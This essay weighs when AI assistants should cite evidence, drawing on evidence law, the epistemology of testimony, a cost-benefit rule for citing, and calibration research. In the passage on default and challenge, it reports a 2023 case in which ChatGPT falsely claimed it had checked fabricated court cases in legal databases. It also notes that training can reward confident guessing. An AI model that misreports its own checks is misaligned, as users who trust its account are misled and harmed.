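American rule-makers have been working on a related problem. Jeffrey Bellin, who co-wrote *Trial by Google*, argues in a forthcoming article that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). If an expert witness uses an AI tool, the court examines the tool's reliability, but a witness who merely typed in the question can escape that examination.

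In 2025, the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections. Trial lawyers feared courts would have to examine location data and surveillance footage that they had long admitted routinely. Other critics thought poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts, and the Department of Justice thought the existing rules were enough.

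The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to put the rule forward for now. It redrafted the text to cover only artificial intelligence and planned to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. The rule is still not in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin would instead extend the hearsay ban, which generally prevents witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to what an AI system told them. The committee thinks hearsay law fits poorly because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

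The redraft also connects Rule 707 to judicial notice, though its text and the committee's note don't quite agree on what is exempt. The text exempts any fact that a court could notice under Rule 201, while the note describes the exemption as covering an AI process whose reliability a court could notice. A court can notice the distance between a street corner and a school without holding that mapping software is always right. It could also find a program reliable in general and still have a wrong output in front of it. It is easy to confuse the two with an assistant as well, but a model's excellent average on factual questions is little evidence that the founding year it has just given is correct.

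### What an assistant can borrow

The two ways a fact can qualify for judicial notice apply fairly well to AI assistants. An assistant could state a fact without evidence if its readers generally know it, such as that Asunción is the capital of Paraguay. If a fact is beyond dispute only because a good source records it, such as Paraguay's population or the year the town of Eliot was founded, the assistant should consult the source. Under a rule based only on whether people were likely to object, an assistant could give the wrong year for Eliot. Rule 201 is better because it requires a judge to find a fact in a good source if it isn't generally known.

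A judge may not rely on private knowledge, such as what she has learned about a bus route by riding it to work, because the parties can't question her about it. For a similar reason, a model's memory shouldn't count as outside support for a claim. Some of what it can state from memory is repeated in thousands of texts, but some comes from one obscure page that the reader can't question it about. Only the widely repeated material resembles the common knowledge on which a judge may rely.

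An assistant that has looked up the election result in the teacher's town should also show her the source, by analogy with the right to be heard under Rule 201. The other side in a lawsuit can't argue that an almanac gives the sunset for the wrong city unless it knows which almanac the judge used. An assistant should also give evidence for a claim it stated without any, whenever the reader asks. But it need not back down when challenged. A judge often keeps to her ruling after hearing an objection, and an assistant that abandoned a correct claim at the first sign of doubt would be treating the objection as evidence.

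The cases about rivers and streets suggest that a claim should be only as detailed as its evidence supports. "About 7 million people" needs less evidence than "6,972,807 people", and an assistant without a source can often give the rounder figure. It has more trouble judging what is generally known in a particular place. The judge in San Francisco knew who was in her courtroom, but an assistant may be talking to a Paraguayan or to someone who has never looked at a map of South America. Wikipedia's editors, who also write for strangers, ask for a source when a reader is likely to challenge a statement.

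### Where the analogy fails

Judicial notice depends on having opposing parties more than the wording of Rule 201 suggests. If the driver's lawyer doesn't object to the time of sunset, the judge can infer that the lawyer saw no chance of winning the point, because he is paid to object. When a user of an assistant says nothing, it may only mean that she didn't notice the error or didn't care. The clearest case is the accusation against the town's previous mayor, who would have a lawyer in court but has nobody to speak for him in the teacher's conversation.

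An assistant also has no independent judge. In court, a party who wants to avoid proving a fact has to persuade the judge that it is beyond dispute, while an assistant both makes the claim and decides whether it needs proof. Judges can also take notice on their own initiative, as Posner more or less did, but they do so in public, with lawyers watching and usually a higher court above them. If a model wrongly treats a claim as common knowledge, no one may ever notice the error. Morgan's complaint about rulings that leave no trace in the record applies to every such claim.

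Courts also need to end arguments. A civil jury can't keep reopening the question of when the sun set, so it makes sense to treat the judge's decision as conclusive, even if that occasionally leads to a ruling like the one about X-rays. The teacher doesn't have to reach a verdict. She can ask again next week, look elsewhere, or disbelieve the assistant. The drafters' reasons for siding with Morgan concerned what a jury should hear, so they don't apply to her. Thayer and Wigmore's looser idea suits her conversation better. The assistant may state an undisputed fact without proof, and the fact is accepted until she or anyone else has a reason to contest it.

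## The case for believing a speaker until there is reason to doubt

Outside court, people routinely accept claims without proof. A visitor asks a passer-by where the museum is, is told it is two streets away, and walks there. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles her to believe the answer. If a hearer needs no special reason to believe a speaker, an assistant could reasonably make claims without evidence most of the time. If she does need one, the assistant may have to supply it, most obviously by citing a source.

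Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable before believing him, and that these reasons must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as what she has seen for herself. Anti-reductionists defend default trust, the view that she may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. Both sides would trust a friend with a long record of honesty and doubt a known liar, but they disagree about speakers whose reliability the hearer knows nothing about.

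### Hume's witnesses and Reid's children

David Hume gave the classic reductionist argument in his essay on miracles (1748). He argued that only experience can teach us that one kind of event goes with another, and that a report and the fact it describes are separate events. He concluded that we trust witnesses because of "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", having seen that facts usually match reports. Where experience is mixed, he said we should subtract the smaller number of cases from the larger. If reports of a certain kind had proved true 90 times and false 10 times, the next one would carry the weight of 80 cases.

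Hume thought a hearer should also weigh her own experience of the kind of thing reported. He held that an Indian prince who had never seen frost "reasoned justly" when he at first refused to believe in it. But the prince was wrong, and a hearer who follows Hume's method will likewise reject some true reports merely because her own experience is narrow.

Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), thought that trust came before experience. He believed that God had given people two dispositions that fit together. By the principle of veracity, speakers tend to say what they think, and even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. By the principle of credulity, hearers tend to believe what people tell them. He argued for the second principle like this:

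1. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grew.
2. Small children would then be the least trusting people, and the most experienced adults would be the most trusting.
3. In fact, children believe almost everything, and adults learn to doubt.
4. So trust is natural, and experience limits it.

Reid added that a child who waited for evidence could never learn anything from a teacher. Speakers could not solve the problem by promising to be honest, because a hearer would have to trust the words of the promise.

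Psychologists have cast doubt on the third step. In *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010) reviewed research on children's learning and argued that children treat informants with "reasonable scepticism". Shieber, in *Presumptivism*, describes children who quickly work out which of two strangers is more reliable and keep using that judgement. But Reid needs only the weaker claim that trust comes first and doubt corrects it. Shieber thinks something close to Reid's two principles would be supported by a recent psychological theory that people presume honesty by default.

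A harder problem is that a tendency can be natural without being justified, as children's liking for sugar shows. Reid has to answer that credulity works because speakers mostly tell the truth, so it is safe only among speakers who are disposed to do so.

### Could anyone check?

C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), attacked Hume's argument by asking whose observation he meant by "our observation". If he meant each hearer's own, nobody has observed nearly enough, since hardly anyone has compared reports with facts across history, medicine and geography. If he meant the observations of humanity as a whole, a hearer knows of those only through other people's reports, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. Yet we plainly know a great deal from testimony, so Coady concluded that our right to believe it can't depend on having checked that it is generally reliable.

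The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the circle with three speakers. A listener relies on Bill to confirm what Alice said, and on Carly to confirm that Bill is honest. To check Carly, the listener must go back to Alice or Bill, or find a fourth person.

Citations don't remove the need to trust someone. If the teacher opens a link to a census page, she takes the statistics office's word instead of the assistant's. Even people who want a source for every claim have to stop checking somewhere, and at that point they rely on default trust or something like it.

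However, Coady's argument shows only that a hearer can't establish that testimony in general is reliable. She may still be able to judge whether a particular speaker is reliable on a particular subject.

Tyler Burge argued for default trust from the nature of reason, in a 1993 article called "Content Preservation":

1. If a hearer understands a message, she may presume that it came from a rational source, unless something suggests otherwise.
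2. Reason aims at truth, so she may presume that a rational source is a guide to the truth.
3. She is therefore entitled to accept what she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

Burge called this entitlement a priori, meaning that it doesn't rest on the hearer's experience of speakers. He compared it to memory. Someone working through a long proof may rely on her memory of the earlier lines without first testing how good it is.

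Critics usually attack the second step, since a rational person may have good reasons to lie. Language models raise more doubt about the first. Burge argued in 1998 that a person could gain a priori knowledge of a theorem from a computer's proof. But each line of such a proof follows from earlier lines by rules that people chose because they preserve truth. A language model can produce an equally intelligible sentence about a town's founding year without any information about the town.

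### The charge of gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker accepts that nobody can vouch for testimony as a whole, but she doesn't think this justifies default trust. The argument in "Against Gullibility" (1994) goes roughly as follows:

1. Speakers may be dishonest or mistaken, and the danger varies with the person and the subject.
2. An adult hearer can usually judge a particular speaker on a particular occasion, from what she has noticed about people and about this person.
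3. If she believes him without doing so, she will believe false claims as readily as true ones.
4. So she should monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and believe them only if she has grounds to think them trustworthy.

Fricker later gives the example of someone reading an anonymous blogger on a website picked at random. The reader has no evidence against the blogger, so an anti-reductionist seems bound to say that the reader may believe whatever the blogger writes.

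Opponents have attacked both the demand for grounds and the value of monitoring. A traveller in a new country knows almost nothing about the passer-by who directs her to her hotel, yet she seems justified in believing him. Tim Kenyon replies that she can use the context. Few people have anything to gain by lying about where a hotel is. Small children can't assess their parents' reliability, so Fricker exempts them. Opponents may need the same exemption, because a child who can't weigh reasons for trust probably can't weigh reasons for doubt either.

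Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber raise a more awkward objection, based on evidence that people are poor at recognising false testimony. If monitoring speakers doesn't work, requiring it makes knowledge harder to get without protecting anyone from falsehoods. Other researchers interpret the evidence differently.

Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, partly because of an example in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook. It seems to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt it, but she has no idea whether aliens are honest or use English words as we do. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for her to believe the notebook, and so that having no reason to doubt a report isn't enough to justify believing it. Perrine argues in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that Lackey has not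 produced a successful counterexample.

Lackey holds that the hearer needs some positive reason to believe the speaker, though only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and that the speaker must in fact be reliable. This divides the work sensibly between an assistant's reader, who needs modest grounds for trust, and its developer, who must build a reliable model. But the reader can't tell from those grounds whether the developer has succeeded. Two readers could trust two assistants for the same reasons, and only one reader would be justified if only one assistant were reliable.

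### Default and challenge

These arguments concern what a hearer may believe. Robert Brandom started instead from the responsibility a speaker takes on by asserting something. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes assertion as both a licence for the hearer and a commitment by the speaker. If Ana tells Ben that the bridge is closed, Ben may repeat it and plan his journey around it, and Ana becomes responsible for defending it. If someone questions Ben, he can refer them to Ana.

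Michael Williams developed this idea into a default-and-challenge model (*Problems of Knowledge*, 2001), in which a speaker is entitled to a claim until someone properly challenges it. The speaker must then give reasons for the claim or withdraw it. On the rival view, which Williams called prior grounding, a speaker isn't entitled to a claim until he has adequate evidence for it.

Someone who challenges a claim has duties too. J. L. Austin made this point in 1946 with the example of a man who says there is a goldfinch in the garden and that he can tell by its red head. If someone objects that other birds have red heads, the man should answer, because the objection identifies a way he could be wrong. He needn't prove that the bird isn't stuffed unless there is some special reason to suspect it. So asking "How do you know?" can be improper if the person asking has no particular doubt. If every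 claim needed a source, each source would need another, but on this view a speaker can stop giving reasons when nobody has a specific doubt left.

Taken literally, the model implies that an assistant hardly ever has to give a source before someone asks for one. Brandom's examples of claims a speaker is entitled to make by default are that there have been black dogs and that he has ten fingers, and few people would want a source for either.

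But sometimes a challenge exists before the speaker makes the claim. If two candidates had both declared victory in the mayoral election, anyone announcing the winner would know the objection and ought to answer it in advance. Test results can also raise a challenge in advance. Li's finding that models often get founding years wrong is a specific reason to doubt any founding year that a model states from memory. The teacher hasn't read Li and won't raise the objection, but the assistant's developer can know about it, and it seems fair to treat a published weakness as a challenge to every claim of that kind.

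Believing speakers by default also depends on their answering challenges honestly. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) describes a lawyer who, in 2023, asked ChatGPT whether several court cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of doing. The cases didn't exist, and a judge fined the lawyer and a colleague. The lawyer was right to ask, but he got only another assertion without evidence. An assistant that can search could have looked for the cases in a database and either linked to them or found that they weren't there.

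### What a speaker may assert

Another group of philosophers has looked for the rule that makes an assertion proper in the first place. Timothy Williamson's answer is that one must assert only what one knows. He supports it with some familiar facts about conversation:

- Before a lottery result comes out, it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that her ticket has lost, even if there are ten million tickets. The claim is almost certainly true, but nobody knows it yet.
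- "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd.
- People respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker does know.

Lackey thinks it is too strict to require that speakers know what they assert. She describes a schoolteacher, Stella, who believes in creationism but tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Stella doesn't believe what she says, so she can't know it, yet she seems to be doing her job well. Lackey's rule is that a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it, and should assert it at least partly for that reason.

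A model that guesses a founding year breaks both rules, even if the guess is right. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes is more lenient because it puts a confident right answer first, however the model arrived at it. Lackey's rule seems easier to adapt to a machine because it doesn't require the speaker to believe anything. A developer could ask whether the information available to the model made the claim reasonable.

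Neither rule by itself requires the speaker to show her evidence. A speaker who knows that Asunción is the capital of Paraguay may say so. If she doesn't know the population, she should look it up, hedge or keep quiet. Once she has looked it up, she may state that without a source too. For an assistant, then, the rules govern when to search more than when to cite.

Lackey later described a case that comes closer to requiring a source. An oncologist returns from a day off, and a competent colleague tells her that one of her patients has pancreatic cancer, without giving any details. She hasn't seen the scans. She knows the diagnosis because a reliable expert told her, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply announce it to the patient as her own. The patient expects his specialist to understand the basis for the diagnosis and be able to explain it.

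If that is right, some roles require more than knowledge. An assistant that tells the teacher the maximum dose of paracetamol is doing something like a pharmacist's job, and she may reasonably expect more from it than the number. It could name the official guidance and mention who needs to take less. This is a reason to offer evidence unasked, even when the assistant's claim is almost certainly right. The reason is weaker for claims where nobody expects expertise, such as how to spell a street name.

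### Whether a chatbot can testify

None of these philosophers wrote mainly about machines, and several of their arguments depend on the speaker being a person. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine can't really assert anything. On his view, a speaker can assert something sincerely only if he can also say what he doesn't believe, and a machine whose output departs from its internal state has merely broken down.

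Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, draw a similar conclusion from the social side of testimony. They think we can rely on AI systems, as we rely on a speedometer, but can't trust them. We can trust human speakers partly because they risk their reputations when they deceive us. A driver whose speedometer fails may be annoyed but hasn't been betrayed. Álvarez and Espinosa acknowledge that AI systems can be useful, and mention a boy who had seen 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got an accurate diagnosis.

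*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) suggests that chatbot users play a game of make-believe. They treat the chatbot as a character who answers questions, as an audience treats an actor as Caesar, usually without being deluded. They can still learn facts this way, even though the chatbot doesn't assert anything. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something, whereas she would learn nothing from a Ouija board.

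Mallory compares chatbots with pocket calculators. A calculator doesn't mean anything by "2", but its outputs reliably correspond to the right answers, so people can depend on it. How reliable a chatbot's outputs are depends on its training data and design, so he doesn't offer a general theory of when to believe one.

According to one argument in the testimony literature, sincerity matters less to a reader than it may seem. On the assurance view, a hearer is justified partly because the speaker has personally vouched for the claim to her. Lackey objects with an example in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do. Your friend vouched for the claim only to you, but it is hard to see why that would make your belief any better supported than hers.

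A chatbot's reader is in a position similar to Evelyn's. She has the words and perhaps some information about how reliable they are, but nobody has given her a personal assurance. She loses someone to complain to, which matters if the claim is an accusation against a former mayor. She may also lose some accuracy, because fear for their reputation helps keep people honest. The developer has a reputation too, but it probably won't suffer much from one wrong founding year.

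Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes that philosophers treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier to answer a particular question, and see whether the comparison holds, instead of redefining testimony to fit machines. His test, adapted from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, requires that the features that produce the result in the human case have counterparts in the machine, and that no known difference interferes with their effect.

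People choosing between two human experts in a field they don't understand would look at the experts' track records, their biases and what other experts say. Bell seems correct to argue that AI systems have close counterparts to these, and that people can use them to judge which of two systems is more likely to be right, even though machines lack beliefs.

It is less clear that Bell's method supports default trust. Reid's case for credulity rests on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and Burge's rests on the presence of a rational source. Bell lists sincerity and belief among the things that human testifiers have and AI systems lack. Both arguments for default trust depend on those two features, so the comparison fails Bell's own test unless something else can replace them.

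### Judging a source one can't see into

If a reader shouldn't simply trust a chatbot, perhaps she can assess it as she assesses other strangers. Magnus doubts it. He goes through five methods that people use on websites and other unfamiliar sources:

- Readers trust established authorities. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it models how people talk about the world and has no separate model of the world itself.
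- People who write like physicists usually know some physics. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.
- A reader can ask whether a claim is plausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a claim from a chatbot, because its guesses look the same as its firm answers.
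- She can test a source on what she already knows and then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about risk in science fairly well, then get the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis wrong.
- She can compare several sources. Asking one chatbot several times adds little, and if she is going to consult other sources anyway, Magnus wonders why she would ask the chatbot at all.

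Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT in 2023. Today's assistants can search, and a link lets the reader judge the authority of the page and compare it with others, so much of his argument doesn't apply to claims backed by a link. His remark about authority also looks too sweeping now that models solve famous problems in mathematics. But his points about style and about testing a source on subjects the reader already knows still apply to claims made without evidence. They may matter more with better models, because a reader who has found twenty answers correct is unlikely to examine the next one.

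Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe two features of these models that together make this problem worse. Users can't see the training data or follow how the model reached an answer, and the conversation is so easy that they stop noticing the tool, as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer. They notice it again when it gives an absurd answer. In March 2023, ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, nearly three centuries after Leonardo's death, but a reader who had never heard of Leonardo would have missed the error.

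Fricker's proposal that listeners monitor a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness fails with AI assistants for the same reason. A liar may hesitate or have an obvious motive, but a model that invents a date has no motive and gives no outward sign that it has done so. Losing these cues may matter little, though, if people are as bad at spotting human liars as some psychologists think.

Heersmink and colleagues also consider the clues that the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested laypeople use to choose between experts, including track record and the opinion of other experts. A specialist can check a particular answer from a large language model, but no expert can vouch for the model as a whole the way an engineer can vouch for a thermometer, which someone understands. Heersmink and colleagues argue that being trustworthy includes signalling what one can and can't be trusted with, so an assistant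 that is weak on dates should make that clear.

### Trust by record and by topic

One could reply that a measured record of accuracy can replace sincerity as a reason to believe a speaker, just as people trust a thermometer because it is accurate. If tests show that a model almost never gets capital cities wrong, a teacher who asks it for the capital of Paraguay has better reason to believe its answer, "Asunción", than to believe most things strangers tell her, because nobody has tested the strangers.

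Magnus objects that such figures are hard to use. A result for ChatGPT implies nothing about Gemini, and companies change their models between conversations. Accuracy also varies with the topic and the wording of the question. These are good reasons to test each version on many kinds of question, but they don't show that testing is pointless. A person's reliability also varies with the topic.

Accepting this reply means agreeing with much of what Hume says, because trust based on a tested record is a conclusion from experience, not a default. But the reader still needs some default trust. The teacher hasn't run the tests herself. She takes the word of the people who did or, more likely, has a vague impression that assistants are good at this sort of thing. Her earned trust in the machine therefore depends on ordinary trust in people, and if Coady is right, she could hardly avoid this.

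A speaker's track record also covers only particular subjects. Fricker pointed out that one's friends may be excellent witnesses to their own taste in music and poor ones about politics. A chatbot's reliability depends largely on how many people have written about the subject. As Robin Hill points out in Communications of the ACM, its answer at least tells the reader what a lot of people say. That makes it about as good as an almanac for the capital of Paraguay, but it may be less reliable for the founding year of a small town, which almost nobody may have written about.

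An assistant would have to earn default trust topic by topic, and the topics may need to be very narrow. "Paraguay" is too broad, since a model may know the capital but not who won last month's mayoral election. "Famous bridges" is too broad if a model knows the bridges' names but not their dates. Readers can't be expected to know where an assistant is reliable, but its developer can measure this. The developer could then let the assistant assert claims without evidence on topics where its record is excellent, and require a source where its record is poor or unknown.

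Default trust would let the assistant state both the capital and the paracetamol limit without evidence, assuming its record on standard doses is good, as it probably is. The rule treats the two claims alike because it depends only on whether the reader has reason to doubt them, even though a wrong dose could destroy the teacher's liver and a wrong capital would only embarrass her.

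## The case for matching evidence to the risk of error

On the view that evidence should match the risk of error, an assistant should give evidence for the claims that are most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm if they were. A mistake about the maximum dose of paracetamol could do more harm than a mistake about the capital of Paraguay, so the dose needs evidence more, even if the model were equally likely to be right about both. Searching for evidence makes the reader wait and including it makes the answer longer, so the assistant should offer it only when the expected benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

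### A simple decision rule

One can write this balance as a formula. The version below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the claim's error risk.
- *L* is the loss if the claim is false and the reader believes it.
- *q* is the chance that backing the claim prevents the loss, either because the search corrects the model or because the reader opens the source and spots the mistake.
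- *k* is the cost of backing the claim, which the reader pays whether or not the claim is true.

If the assistant makes a bare assertion, the expected loss is *pL*. If it backs the claim, some errors still get through, and the expected loss plus the cost is *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *k*. Backing is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

*pqL* > *k*.

The assistant should therefore back a claim once its error risk exceeds the threshold *p\** = *k*/(*qL*).

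Suppose backing a claim with evidence takes 1 unit of effort and prevents half the harm from errors, measured on the same scale. If an error would do 100 units of harm, backing the claim is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. If an error would do 5 units of harm, the threshold is 40 percent. An assistant that is 90 percent sure of a claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so it should back the claim in the first case and may simply assert it in the second.

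The threshold depends on what readers do with sources. If they rarely open links and searching rarely corrects the model, *q* might be only 0.1, and the threshold for the serious mistake rises from 2 to 10 percent. People who ignore citations would then get fewer of them. That makes sense for each reader, but it's a problem for anyone who hopes citations will teach people to check.

The assistant can also apply the rule twice, first to searching and then to citing. Suppose a low-stakes claim (*L* = 5) has a 50 percent risk of error, which a search would cut to 4 percent. Searching is worthwhile because 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, which exceeds the original burden of 1. Most of that burden is the wait for the search, so once the search is done, adding the link might impose a burden of only 0.05. The assistant should then add it, because the same calculation with the remaining risk gives 0.04 × 0.5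 × 5 = 0.1.

### True claims that people doubt

So far the rule ignores readers who doubt a true claim. Suppose the reader doubts it with probability *d*, and settling the doubt is worth *B* to her. The assistant should then back the claim when

*pqL* + *dB* > *k*.

(Strictly, the second term should be multiplied by 1 − *p*, because it applies only if the claim is true, but this makes little difference when *p* is small.)

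For example, someone who has taken a dangerous overdose of paracetamol may feel well for the first day. A model is probably right about this, but the claim surprises people. With *p* = 0.01, *L* = 100, *d* = 0.3 and *B* = 4, the risk term is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1, so on risk alone the assistant should assert the claim. The doubt term adds 1.2, which brings the total to 1.7, so the assistant should cite a source.

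The table applies the same rule to this claim, the teacher's six claims and the founding year of Eliot, Maine, with *k* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *B* = 4 throughout.

| Claim | *p* | *L* | *d* | Risk term | Doubt term | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asunción is the capital | 0.005 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | assert |
| About 7 million people | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | back, just |
| Result of last month's election | 0.7 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.2 | back |
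| Why the previous mayor left | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 15 | 2 | back |
| 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours | 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | assert |
| Eight tablets make 4 grams | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | assert |
| An overdose may cause no symptoms for a day | 0.01 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | back |
| The year Eliot was founded | 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a tie |

*L* must be large in the mayor's row because the loss includes the damage to him. The rule lets the assistant state the paracetamol limit without evidence, which is a less comfortable result. If a destroyed liver counts as 1,000 instead of 100, the risk term rises to 5 and the rule calls for evidence. No measurement can settle which figure is right. A company that adopted such a rule would be judging how much liver damage to its users matters compared with their time.

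### Errors that everybody believes

The risk term and the courts' rule often agree. Under both, the assistant can state the capital without proof but should give evidence for what it says about the missing money. They differ when a claim is true but people doubt it, such as the claim that 0.999… equals 1. The risk term is then close to zero, so only the doubt term gives the assistant a reason to offer an argument.

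A rule based on disputes and a rule based on the risk of error differ most when a claim is false but nobody doubts it. The dispute rule accepts the claim, as a New York court did in *Gilbert v. Klar* when X-rays were said to be nearly harmless. The risk rule would in principle catch the error, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone objects.

In practice, matching evidence to risk protects readers from the model's own mistakes but does little about mistakes the model shares with its sources. If a model gives the wrong founding year for Eliot, the written record is still right, so a developer can measure how often such errors happen, and a search can correct them. In 1928, however, the books themselves were wrong about X-rays. An assistant trained on those books would have repeated their error every time, a search would have led it back to the same books, and a test written by the experts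 of the day would have marked the answer correct. The estimate of *p* would have been far too low, and *q* would have been close to zero.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to the risk rule, but without the numbers. Under this version, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, influence what the user does. It should consider how uncertain it is (roughly *p*) and how much harm a wrong answer could cause (roughly *L*), from minor embarrassment to serious physical injury.

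But this guideline only calls for a hedge, such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date". The assistant should also avoid percentages by default, so a reader who sees "I think" can't tell a 10 percent risk of error from a 40 percent one. OpenAI mentions citations in a passage about topics with several perspectives, where the assistant should describe the significant views fairly and provide sources "when appropriate". Hedging therefore depends mainly on the risk of error, while citing depends at least partly on disagreement. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI has updated the document twice since then. The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

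Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. If Claude contradicts a health agency, many readers will reasonably doubt it, so it ought to show its evidence.

Anthropic also compares relying on an AI system to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything. It considers such reliance healthy only if people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. Hedges and citations help with this if they appear mostly on the claims that are likely to be wrong.

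### Estimating the chance of error

None of this works unless the assistant has some estimate of *p*. Researchers have three main ways of getting one from the model itself.

The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. That probability can be a good measure of the model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, but it is a poor measure for ordinary prose. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, so each one can have a low probability even when the model is certain of the fact.

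A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is. This takes little compute and works with any product, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in models trained on human feedback, asking for a number, or for several guesses with a probability for each, can give better calibration than token probabilities. But prompting alone doesn't reliably fix overconfidence.

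The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and the share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. If a model gives 1810 as Eliot's founding year in seven answers out of ten, its confidence is 70 percent. If it is well calibrated, it is right on about 70 percent of the questions with that score. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, which is a lot for deciding whether to add a link.

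*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its statements of confidence are poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Before writing its answer, an assistant also has to decide whether to search. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a measure that suits this decision, in which the model estimates how likely it is to get a question right before it tries to answer.

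### How well calibrated are current models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models, three times each, and asked for a percentage with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

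They scored the results with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower averages are better. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25 percent confidence would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. It nearly always gave either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent.

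The Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first even though it was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, which is a hopeful sign for the stronger models released since. But Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worse than the company's older ones, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

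### What training does to confidence

A model trained only to predict text tends to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose the model is 70 percent confident in its answers to a certain group of questions, but only 60 percent of those answers are right. It would predict the text better if it gave those answers a lower probability. Training rewards better prediction, so it should already have corrected an error this easy to fix.

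Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with between 0.5 and 70 billion weights, measuring confidence by how much repeated answers agreed. On four sets of questions, the models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were no longer reliably so after the reinforcement learning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or when they reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers' theory is that a model can be calibrated in this way only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

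Reinforcement learning often gives the model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores the same as an answer the model knows, and admitting uncertainty scores nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many invented facts to training and tests that reward such guessing.

Developers can change the rewards. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a bonus for right answers that agree with the model's other attempts at the question and for wrong answers that disagree with them. A model trained this way should answer more consistently when it is right than when it is wrong, which would make agreement between its answers a better sign that they are correct. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) instead uses the model's own token probabilities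 as the reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy.

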